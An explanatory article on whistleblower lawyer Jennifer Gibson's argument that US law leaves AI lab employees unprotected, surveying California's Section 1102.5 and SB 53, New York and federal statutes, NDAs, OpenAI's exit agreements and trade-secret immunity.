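# Jennifer Gibson's case that existing law leaves AI lab whistleblowers unprotected

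## Who Jennifer Gibson is and what she argues

Jennifer Gibson is an American lawyer who represents whistleblowers. She co-founded Psst.org, a nonprofit for people in technology companies and government who have seen something at work that troubles them, and became its executive director in February 2026. Gibson argues that US law can leave AI lab employees who warn of a serious danger without protection from retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. The law mostly protects workers who report that an employer has broken a law, and few laws so far govern how companies build AI systems, even dangerous ones.

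### From drone strikes to technology companies

Gibson has a law degree from Stanford and is a member of the California bar, though she works from the United Kingdom. She spent ten years at Reprieve, a British human-rights group, where her title was "Head of Extrajudicial Killings". According to Psst's *About US*, she investigated the cases of civilian victims of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Libya and elsewhere, and litigated in domestic and international courts. Some of that work relied on disclosures by national security insiders. Gibson told TIME in January 2025 that many of those insiders went to jail, and that civil society, her own side, had "failed to really protect" them.

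She then became legal director of The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, where she worked with Mark MacGann, the former Uber executive who leaked the Uber Files. Over the years, she noticed that people who came forward in a group tended to fare better than people who came forward alone. That observation led her to found Psst in September 2024 with Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras. Psst is meant to get around what Gibson calls the "first mover problem," in which several people in a company may share a worry but never find out about each other because nobody wants to speak first. It offers them free legal advice and a way to find colleagues with the same concern.

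Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that Psst had five employees and a network of outside lawyers. Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network, for *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, that Psst received roughly 100 requests for help in its first year. In one of its first cases, a group of former Microsoft employees disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while advertising the same technology as a way to cut carbon emissions.

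Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, is the best known of Psst's recent clients. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, hired him in 2021 and fired him in April 2025, citing poor performance, CyberScoop reported. Baig says the company was punishing him for his security warnings, including one that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data. He sued Meta that September. Gibson led Psst's support for him, and Psst found him an employment lawyer who would take the case at no cost to him. In Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, she said Meta chose to attack the messenger instead of fixing the problems.

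None of these well-known cases involves a lab employee warning that an AI model could cause a catastrophe. Psst may have handled such cases privately, since most of its clients want to stay anonymous. But Gibson's publicly known experience is her long work with people who speak up against large companies and governments, and her claims about AI labs extend what she has seen there to a related setting.

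### How whistleblower law works

Most American workers are employed "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them at any time, for a good reason, a bad one or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. Most OpenAI staff work on these terms, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. A whistleblower statute is an exception that forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish someone for one specific reason.

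No single federal statute makes that exception for private-sector workers in general, but there are dozens of narrower ones. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget that there are about 60 federal whistleblower laws, covering subjects from meat safety to tax evasion. States have their own statutes, and judges in many states have created further exceptions case by case. To find out whether any of these protections apply, a worker has to go through the same questions for each law.

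Whistleblower laws differ in whom they cover, what a worker may report, and who may receive the report. Some cover only employees, leaving out contractors and unpaid advisers. Many protect only reports that a law or regulation has been broken (violation-based protection). Others also protect reports of a serious risk to the public where nobody has broken any rule (danger-based protection). Under either kind, a worker who turns out to be wrong is usually still protected if the belief was reasonable. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025), a report by Wilson, Gibson and three colleagues, distinguishes three levels of recipient: the employer itself, a government body such as a regulator, and everybody else, which in practice often means the press. A worker's report that meets a law's requirements on all these points is a protected disclosure. If it fails any of them, that law leaves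 the worker as unprotected as at-will employment did.

The protection also typically comes only after a worker has been fired. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the worker can then sue or file a complaint with a government agency, and perhaps win money or the old job back. So a person deciding whether to speak is taking a risk on how a judge or an official will later read the statute.

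Baig's lawsuit shows that suspecting a violation may not be enough to protect a whistleblower, because the particular statute has to cover that kind of violation. He said he had reported possible breaches of an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But he sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports of securities violations and certain kinds of fraud. In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the claim because the complaint did not adequately tie his reports to breaches of securities rules or to the elements of fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). She allowed him to try again, and the ruling did not settle whether his warnings were accurate or why Meta fired him. He has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's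 Suit Axed For Good* reports that Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case permanently, arguing in part that Baig had still not shown that the managers responsible knew of his reports.

### The argument, step by step

Gibson has made her case in interviews, on a panel and in the 2025 report. Put together, it has five steps.

1. **Protection usually depends on a legal violation.** Wilson and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as New York, where a worker can also report a serious and specific danger to public health or safety. California, home to most of the companies that build the most advanced models, has a general whistleblower statute that covers only violations. The federal laws that a technology worker might use also require illegal conduct, or something that seriously misleads investors.

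2. **Little about building dangerous AI is illegal.** The report's wording is blunter: "at the moment nothing is illegal". Taken literally that is too strong, since laws against fraud or theft bind an AI company like any other. But the same sentence also contains a narrower claim, that no law specifically governs the development of dangerous AI, and the argument needs only the narrower one.

3. **So many reports of danger have no protection.** LawAI, writing before California passed its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives an example. Internal tests show that a model can, with a little coaxing, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. A tester who takes this to the government has reported something that almost anyone would want the government to know, and unless the release broke some law, California's general statute would not protect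 the tester.

4. **Workers cannot tell in advance whether the law covers them.** This is the step Gibson herself has put most memorably. "If nothing is currently illegal in AI, how do you know you're covered?" she asked on a panel in October 2025, as Wick (2025), in *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*, reported. She went on to ask how a worker would know when to report, or to whom.

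5. **The public loses information that only insiders have.** A worker who might lose a career over a report, and who cannot find out beforehand whether the law is on their side, has a strong reason to keep quiet. Wilson and colleagues think the loss is especially bad in AI, because judging the risks of a system often takes close familiarity with it and government agencies have few people with the technical skill.

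The first three steps are claims about the law, and a lawyer could challenge them by finding statutes that protect more than Gibson allows. Even if the lawyer were right, the fourth step could still hold. Suppose a court would protect the tester in LawAI's example, on a public policy theory that nobody has yet tried on an AI company. The tester does not know that when they have to decide. LawAI similarly observes that whistleblowers often cannot predict whether protections created by judges will apply, even with a lawyer's help. Wilson and colleagues also quote an anonymous AI employee who knew of no government channel for reports and believed that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. One employee's account is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows how uncertainty can silence someone before any court gets involved.

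Gibson's sense of urgency comes from the fifth step. In August 2025 she told Jones, a reporter at Semafor, that the AI industry was possibly more powerful than the government and was working "at breakneck speed without guardrails". "If nobody's going to regulate," she said, insiders will have to tell the rest of us what is going on. Whistleblowers in most industries supplement inspectors and reporting rules, but Gibson is asking them to replace both, which is a lot to ask of people with no clear protection. She knows this, and has said that raising red flags "should not have to be a heroic act".

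The lack of AI regulation makes insiders especially important, but it also leaves them exposed, because laws that protect only reports of violations can't cover dangers that no rule addresses. Regulating AI would therefore both reduce the reliance on insiders and protect more of what they report. In the meantime, Gibson proposes protecting reports of danger even when no rule has been broken.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the 2025 report

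Gibson's central claim had already appeared in June 2024, three months before Psst existed, in an open letter from 13 current and former employees of AI companies. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter followed a public row over exit agreements that barred departing OpenAI staff from criticising the company. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. That sentence covers steps one to three of Gibson's argument. The letter also covers much of step five. The signatories said that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems,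 but have only weak duties to share some of it with governments and no duty to share any of it with the public.

The signatories asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

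A company can drop such promises, or keep them in a form that nobody trusts. Wilson and colleagues took the letter's complaint to Congress instead. In June 2025 they published a report urging Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect AI workers who report dangers or violations. Senator Chuck Grassley had introduced the bill a month earlier. The report is advocacy and should be read as such, but it contains legal analysis that the letter did not. Wilson and colleagues go through the federal and state protections that an AI worker might try to use, explain where each stops applying, and end with seven demands for a new statute.

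Some OpenAI employees had tried to fit their worries into securities law, on the theory that a company that breaks its public safety promises has misled its investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that, on this theory, employees of a company that never made any promises would have nothing to report even if it built a very dangerous model, so workers at a more careless company would have less protection.

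On one point, the report's proposal is narrower than the letter's. Hilton and colleagues wanted workers to be able to go public as a last resort. Gibson and her co-authors propose protecting reports made inside the company and to the government, and they would keep the ban on revealing trade secrets to the press or the public. This makes the proposal easier for a legislator to accept, but it leaves few other options for a worker whom both the company and the government have ignored.

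In July 2026, AIWI, a nonprofit that works on AI whistleblowing, repeated this basic complaint in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide*. It wrote that whistleblower laws often rely on reports of violations, which a worker cannot make "when no law exists to violate".

### What other dangerous industries have

Wilson and colleagues compare AI with industries where Congress has already protected whistleblowers. Workers in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food safety each have their own federal whistleblower law, as do people who report environmental hazards. AI workers had no federal equivalent when the report came out.

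They examine aviation most closely. An airline mechanic who worries about a repair can raise it with the airline or with the federal government, and the law forbids the airline to retaliate. If it retaliates anyway, the mechanic has 90 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The Federal Aviation Administration can investigate the underlying safety problem. The mechanic may also refuse work that they reasonably believe breaks aviation rules. An engineer at an AI lab with an equally serious worry has no whistleblower law specific to the industry and no obvious agency to contact.

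Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that aviation whistleblowers also face difficulties. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, waited nearly four years for OSHA to finish its investigation and about three more to give a deposition. He killed himself before the deposition was over. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a new AI law should let workers take stalled complaints to federal court.

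The report passes quickly over another complication in the comparison with aviation. Aviation already has many safety rules, so a mechanic who sees something dangerous can often point to a broken rule, and even the right to refuse work depends on those rules. If Congress copied that right word for word into an AI statute, an engineer would have very few rules to point to.

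## How far existing law protects AI workers

Some lawyers think AI workers already have more protection than Gibson's argument suggests. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, agrees with her that California's general whistleblower statute doesn't cover dangers that break no law. But it calls the statute "robust" and notes that most people working on the most advanced models are in California and can use it. *Despite Regulation Lag, AI Whistleblowers Have Protections* (Ronickher and LaGarde, 2023) stated the optimistic view in its title almost two years before Gibson and her co-authors published their report. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, warns in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) of retaliation claims under state law and scrutiny from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

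Those who think existing law protects AI workers have a good argument. A worker can report an AI company under general laws, which cover how it raises money from investors, what it claims to the public and any work it does for the government. The worker usually needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. A good lawyer can therefore often present a serious danger as a suspected violation.

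LawAI's bioweapons example helps test how often existing law protects AI workers. Suppose a large AI lab in California fires the tester, an employee, for telling a federal agency that the lab released the model despite the test results. Assume at first that the lab has said nothing false about its tests and has followed its published safety rules. The laws that might help the tester differ a good deal.

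| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Securities violations and certain kinds of fraud | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | Workers at any company, listed or private | Securities violations | The SEC |
| Federal contractor law | Employees of companies with federal contracts or grants | Waste, violations tied to the contract, serious public dangers | Congress, inspectors general, some other officials and managers |
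| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees in California | Violations of any statute or regulation | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who handle serious AI risks at the largest developers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53's own rules | State Attorney General, federal authorities, supervisors, some colleagues |
| "Public policy" exceptions | Workers in most states | Varies, often only violations | Varies |
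| New York Labor Law § 740 | Employees and independent contractors | Violations and serious public dangers | Supervisors, public bodies |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in Illinois | Violations and serious public dangers | Employers, government agencies |

### An employee in California

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2021) deserves much of the praise LawAI gives it. It covers reports of violations of almost any law, and it protects workers even if the employer only suspects them of planning a report. It also applies when reporting problems is part of the worker's job. This matters to safety testers because, AIWI warns, an employer could otherwise argue that they were only doing their jobs.

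The statute is also fairly easy for employees to use in court. They need only show that the report contributed to their punishment, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by the law firm Work Lawyers. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of the report. An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay, damages for emotional distress and legal fees.

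None of this helps the tester unless the release looked unlawful. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) discuss a similar case, in which a company releases a model capable of devastating cyberattacks and misstates its test results. They think a prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, because some US criminal laws are very broad, but they call the illegality "highly uncertain". The tester could still be protected despite that uncertainty, because a whistleblower needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. But the tester would eventually have to show a court which law the release seemed to break, and fear of what the model could do would not be enough.

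Most states also let workers sue over a firing that violates public policy. Wilson and colleagues count 44 such states, but write that courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that was violated. LawAI is more hopeful and thinks whistleblowing that makes the public safer often qualifies for this protection. State laws differ, so each description may be accurate in some states.

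California's courts look for a policy rooted in a constitution, a statute or a regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), the state's Supreme Court let an inspector sue after he complained that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts, because federal safety regulations supplied the policy. The tester's lawyer could make the same argument using the federal ban on biological weapons. The argument is decent, but a law against making such weapons differs considerably from a law against releasing a model. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that a worker fired for revealing a serious risk might win such a claim, but that people need assurance before they speak. Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, proposes using these claims to strengthen protection for health and safety whistleblowers in general.

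### What SB 53 added

In April 2025, LawAI commented on a draft report by a California working group on advanced AI. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) argued that a new protection for reporting violations would probably be redundant, given § 1102.5, unless it also covered other reports, such as reports of danger. SB 53, which the governor signed that September, does cover reports of danger, within narrow limits.

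The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

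- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The tester now has a good claim. A biological weapon could easily hurt more than 50 people, and the tester again needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real. The law excludes risks from information available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so the company might argue that the information was already public, and that dispute could take a long time to resolve. Still, California law now mostly covers the example that LawAI used in 2025 to show a gap in it.

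SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester should qualify, but an engineer on another team who saw and reported the same results probably would not. The employer must also be a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

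Protection can also depend on who receives the report. SB 53 lists the state Attorney General and federal authorities as recipients but omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must report critical safety incidents there. A tester who reported a danger to that office might lose protection if the danger broke no law.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report. An anonymous channel could help someone who is afraid to be the first to speak, but it is much less useful when, for example, only three people knew about a test, because the company could guess who reported it.

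Gibson has called the law's protections "limited" and "ambiguous", and has objected that they leave out contractors. The law does exclude contractors. LawAI described an earlier draft that covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but set the casualty threshold at 100 people. The final law lowered the threshold and dropped those workers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

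The threshold also excludes many serious harms. OnLabor gives the example of models that draw users into emotional attachments and contribute to psychotic episodes. An employee who revealed this would be warning of a danger to public health, but probably not of a catastrophic risk.

Alexis Ronickher, who co-wrote the optimistic 2023 article, has since sounded closer to Gibson. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg described most AI whistleblowers as still "vulnerable to career retaliation and financial ruin". They object that SB 53 does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. The law does provide for legal fees and for court orders that can stop retaliation during a case.

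Neither SB 53 nor § 1102.5 lists damages for distress, but Work Lawyers explains that employees can get them under § 1102.5 because the claim counts as a tort, a civil wrong. A court might read SB 53 the same way. But only workers who report a violation can fall back on § 1102.5 and its established remedies. The uncertainty about compensation under SB 53 therefore affects workers who report lawful dangers, whose reports Gibson most wants to protect.

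### If the company misdescribed its tests

If the company released the model and told the public that its tests had found nothing alarming, the tester's legal position would be much stronger, because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The tester could report a violation under SB 53 and also rely on § 1102.5.

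SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees outside its narrow definition of a covered employee, such as an engineer on another team, to report violations of the law under § 1102.5. They may report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

Besides prohibiting false statements, California law now requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company committed in its framework to certain safeguards before releasing any model that could help with biological weapons, and then released one without them, the release itself would break the law. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In June 2025, Gibson and her co-authors could fairly write that no law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. That is no longer true in California, where each new duty gives workers another kind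 of violation to report.

These gains depend on SB 53 remaining in force. Ronickher and Rothberg note that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the duties it imposes were preempted, there would be no violations of them to report.

Securities laws may also apply to a misleading statement about tests. The *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, as published by OSHA, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities violations and certain frauds, including to their own supervisors. The U.S. Code's *§ 78u–6*, which contains the whistleblower rules of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, also covers private companies and provides for double back pay, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2018 that an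 employee who complains only inside the company does not meet this definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains. A tester who told only a biosecurity agency would not meet it either.

OpenAI employees turned to securities law in July 2024, when their lawyers wrote to the chair of the SEC. The letter, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* cites, alleged violations of Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to obstruct reports to the SEC. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees objected to harsh non-disparagement terms, to giving up whistleblower rewards, and to needing the company's consent before sharing confidential information with federal authorities. The complaint was largely about the freedom to report, regardless of a report's content, and was still unresolved when Wilson and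 colleagues wrote.

Wilson and colleagues also say the complaint argues that a company defrauds investors when it breaks public safety promises. But they cite an article by Ronickher and LaGarde that appeared ten months before the complaint, so the theory is better judged separately from it. Wilson and colleagues object that a company could simply promise nothing. SB 53 has weakened that objection by requiring large developers to make promises, but each company writes its own framework and can make it vague enough to be hard to break.

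Wilson and colleagues also objected that many AI companies were private. Sarbanes-Oxley applies to companies with shares registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, and companies must register their shares this way to list them on a US exchange. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its employees should now have the protection that Google's and Meta's already had. The main gain is that federal law protects them when they report suspected fraud to a manager, even if they haven't gone to the SEC first.

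A tester worried about bioweapons gains only modest protection, because they would still have to connect the danger to fraud or a securities violation. Baig's claim against Meta failed at that step in March 2026.

### If the tester works in New York or for a government contractor

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". If the tester in the original example worked in New York, and there was still no false statement or broken framework, the tester would not have to identify a violation, and the danger would not have to reach SB 53's threshold.

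Before going to a public body, the worker must usually try in good faith to raise the problem with the employer. New York waives this requirement if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the worker reasonably believes that a supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. At least the second exception seems to fit a company that has read the test results and released the model anyway. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. New legal duties matter less to whistleblowers in New York than in California, because New York workers can already report dangers that break no law.

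Illinois has a similar rule. According to LawAI, it protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". LawAI thinks AI laws should use a similar standard. Gibson's description of American law is therefore wrong for New York and Illinois, although most of the workers concerned are in California. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge the New York exception.

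A federal law on government contractors may help some AI workers. *41 USC 4712* (2013) forbids contractors to punish employees for disclosing certain information, including evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A separate statute has similar wording for defence contractors. Wilson and colleagues leave both out of their survey of federal protections, which is a serious omission because AI companies sell to the government.

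If the tester's employer held such a contract, federal law might protect the tester even without a violation. The tester would have to report the danger to an official the law lists, such as a member of Congress or an inspector general. A court might also want the danger to be connected to the government's contract, although the law's wording requires that connection only for violations and mismanagement. For an employee outside the risk team at a California lab, this may be the best argument available.

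### If the tester is a contractor

Finally, suppose the California tester is self-employed and the lab has hired them for a few months. SB 53 protects only employees, so the tester loses the good claim they had in the original example. Section 1102.5 generally excludes independent contractors too, although Work Lawyers points out that employers sometimes misclassify people, and a worker the law would treat as an employee can still sue. A tester whom a staffing agency employs and sends to the lab is better off, because § 1102.5 also binds businesses that use agency workers.

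In New York the self-employed tester would probably have protection, since § 740 covers independent contractors. Sarbanes-Oxley also covers some outside workers. The Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. They are protected only if they report fraud or a securities violation.

The exclusion of contractors matters more in AI than it might elsewhere, because labs use outside people to test their models. LawAI wanted whistleblower laws to cover these testers for that reason, and had called the draft of SB 53 "close to ideal" on this point. Under the final text, if a lab employee and an outside tester run the same test on a model and send the same warning to a federal agency, SB 53 protects only the employee.

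## How secrecy agreements, trade-secret claims and retaliation keep workers silent

Even when a law protects a worker's report, the worker may have signed a contract that seems to forbid it. Technology companies often require staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise to keep the employer's information confidential. Some have also pressed departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer, even with facts that are already public. A worker who breaks either promise risks a lawsuit.

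### How an NDA deters a report

LawAI explains that US courts generally let adults sign away whatever rights they like, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Judges have sometimes refused to enforce an NDA against a whistleblower for that reason, but workers have to decide whether to speak before they know how a judge would rule. If a lawyer gave the bioweapons tester an 80% chance of winning, the tester would still face a one in five chance of owing damages, and might have to pay legal fees even after winning. The tester would bear that risk even though most of the benefit of the warning would go to the public.

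The company may not have meant to silence anyone. LawAI notes that employers can write NDAs broad enough to deter whistleblowers simply out of caution. Few workers seriously consider refusing to sign while filling in forms for a new job.

Several laws already limit these contracts. Section 1102.5 bars California employers from adopting policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government, SB 53 bars contracts that block the reports of danger it protects, and an SEC rule prohibits obstructing reports. But these limits don't help workers who don't know about them. The anonymous AI employee who believed that reporting to the government would breach a confidentiality agreement may have been wrong about the law, but such a belief can deter someone from reporting even when it is mistaken.

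Wick reported that Gibson said on the October 2025 panel that more than 70% of technology workers have to sign NDAs. Gibson said these agreements once protected trade secrets but now amount to "effectively gagging someone to protect the brand". Wick's article gives no source for the figure, which covers the whole technology industry and may not fit AI labs. It also doesn't measure how many of these NDAs would prevent a safety report, since some may cover only source code and others everything a worker learns. Gibson's claim about protecting the brand has better support, because OpenAI used agreements that did what she describes.

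### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety. He declined to sign an exit agreement that, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, would have permanently barred him from criticising OpenAI, doing anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or revealing that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the company stake they had already earned. News outlets put Kokotajlo's stake at about $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said it was roughly 85% of his family's net worth.

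He refused anyway, because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company. Almost everyone else seems to have signed. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have agreed to them. The agreement was itself secret, so people who signed it could not warn colleagues who left after them.

Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal in an online comment on 11 May 2024, and six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known the agreements allowed this, though Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. The company then promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its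 standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, except for clauses that also bound the company.

OpenAI also told former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. If that is accurate, the threat alone was enough to keep staff silent for years. Even after OpenAI backed down, the confidentiality agreement Kokotajlo had signed on joining still bound him, so he could criticise the company but not reveal what he had learned there in confidence.

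OpenAI then stated that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but this did not satisfy Gibson and her co-authors. Wilson and colleagues found it unclear whether OpenAI was promising not to punish employees who make such disclosures, and thought the statement left out disclosures to Congress. They also questioned how many employees knew about the assurance, understood it and trusted it.

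OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns partly answers the first objection. According to AIWI, which reviewed the policy, it forbids retaliation and allows employees to report to government agencies such as the SEC. But AIWI warns that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. An employee who relied on it and lost their job might still need the protection of a statute.

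Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements and began removing them in June 2024. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its NDAs cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google each scored 7 out of 10, and Meta and xAI scored zero. Except where a statute like SB 53 applies, the companies chose these policies and could reverse them. LawAI observes that the law that had allowed OpenAI's exit agreements did not change when OpenAI withdrew them.

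### The trade-secret immunity and its limits

Trade-secret law can restrain even a worker who has signed no secrecy agreement. A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that has value because it is secret. Employees who wrongfully disclose one can face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing trade secrets, under strict conditions. The worker must disclose the secret in confidence, either to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must also be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The Act separately allows a worker to include a secret in a legal complaint filed under seal, which keeps it out of public view.

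The last condition excludes many of the reports that Gibson wants to protect. Suppose the tester confidentially sends a federal agency the lab's notes on how it trained the model, to explain why the model is so good at biology. This meets the conditions on recipient and confidentiality. But if the lab has broken no law and the tester does not suspect that it has, the tester is not reporting a "suspected violation", and the immunity does not apply.

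That doesn't make the tester liable. The company would still have to show that the notes contained a trade secret and that the disclosure was wrongful. The tester might also have grounds to suspect a violation of law, especially now that SB 53 has created new legal duties. Still, the federal immunity doesn't match state laws that protect reports of danger. New York forbids an employer to fire someone for reporting a serious public danger that breaks no law, but the immunity wouldn't cover that worker if the report contained a trade secret. A worker can also have the immunity but no protection from being fired, because the immunity covers only liability for disclosing the secret.

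### Why companies worry about disclosure

Companies have good reasons to want some limits on what workers can disclose. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a lab could steal a rival's secrets by hiring away an employee who knew them. Those secrets might include the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy of it. Labs would then have less reason to invest in research. LawAI also warns that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. A tester who published the full bioweapons results to prove the model was dangerous might make an attack more likely.

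Wilson and colleagues first reply that a warning need not contain a trade secret. A lab's training techniques, and perhaps its safety procedures, may be secret, but the finding that a model poses a substantial risk may not be. This reply works well for a short warning but less well once an official asks for proof, which may include the prompts, the test design and details of the model. A company could also argue that the result itself is valuable to rivals, for example if it reveals that a new training method worked unusually well.

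Their second reply, that whistleblowers can give secrets to the authorities privately, is better. Under their proposal, it would remain illegal to give those secrets to competitors, the press or the public. They cite a federal safety rule on hazardous chemicals that requires employers to share trade secrets with the people who investigate accidents and audit compliance, but lets employers ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Private disclosure addresses both of LawAI's concerns, as long as the agency can keep the information confidential. LawAI suggests sending reports to an office that already has experience handling sensitive AI information.

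Wilson and colleagues say that there are few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by revealing its trade secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. They cite Theranos, where three whistleblowers revealed that the company's blood-testing technology did not work. But they offer no count of such leaks, which may be rare partly because the law punishes them. The rarity of leaks under today's rules is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the law protected far more disclosures. Their argument is reasonable support for the narrow change that Gibson and her co-authors want, which would keep the penalties for public leaks.

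### How afraid AI workers are

There is less evidence about how often fear silences AI workers than about what their contracts contain. Wilson and colleagues rely on an anonymous survey of AI employees by OAISIS/Third Opinion, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders and to which co-author Karl Koch belonged. They report that employees did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation for using them. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured channel.

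The report does not say how many people answered or how OAISIS found them, with the full results to come later. Three selected quotations cannot show how common these fears are. But the first respondent raises a problem that statutes handle poorly. Someone who stops getting invitations to important meetings may struggle to prove that anything happened, while a fired worker can at least point to a date and a decision.

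Gibson told GIJN, the investigative journalism network, that she thought the technology industry had learned a lesson from Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents: "We need to lock down our information better and surveil our employees better". She said people now come to Psst knowing less of the full story, and some had important information, "but not enough to risk everything". Mark MacGann, who once carried suitcases of Uber's records to a reporter, thinks surveillance has made such a leak impossible.

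These are the impressions of people who work with whistleblowers, and Gibson mostly hears from workers who are already worried. But if she is right, tighter control of information also weakens a worker's legal position. Most whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief, and an engineer who has seen only one test result out of ten will find it harder to show that theirs was reasonable. This is part of the case for Psst's attempt to match colleagues who share a concern.

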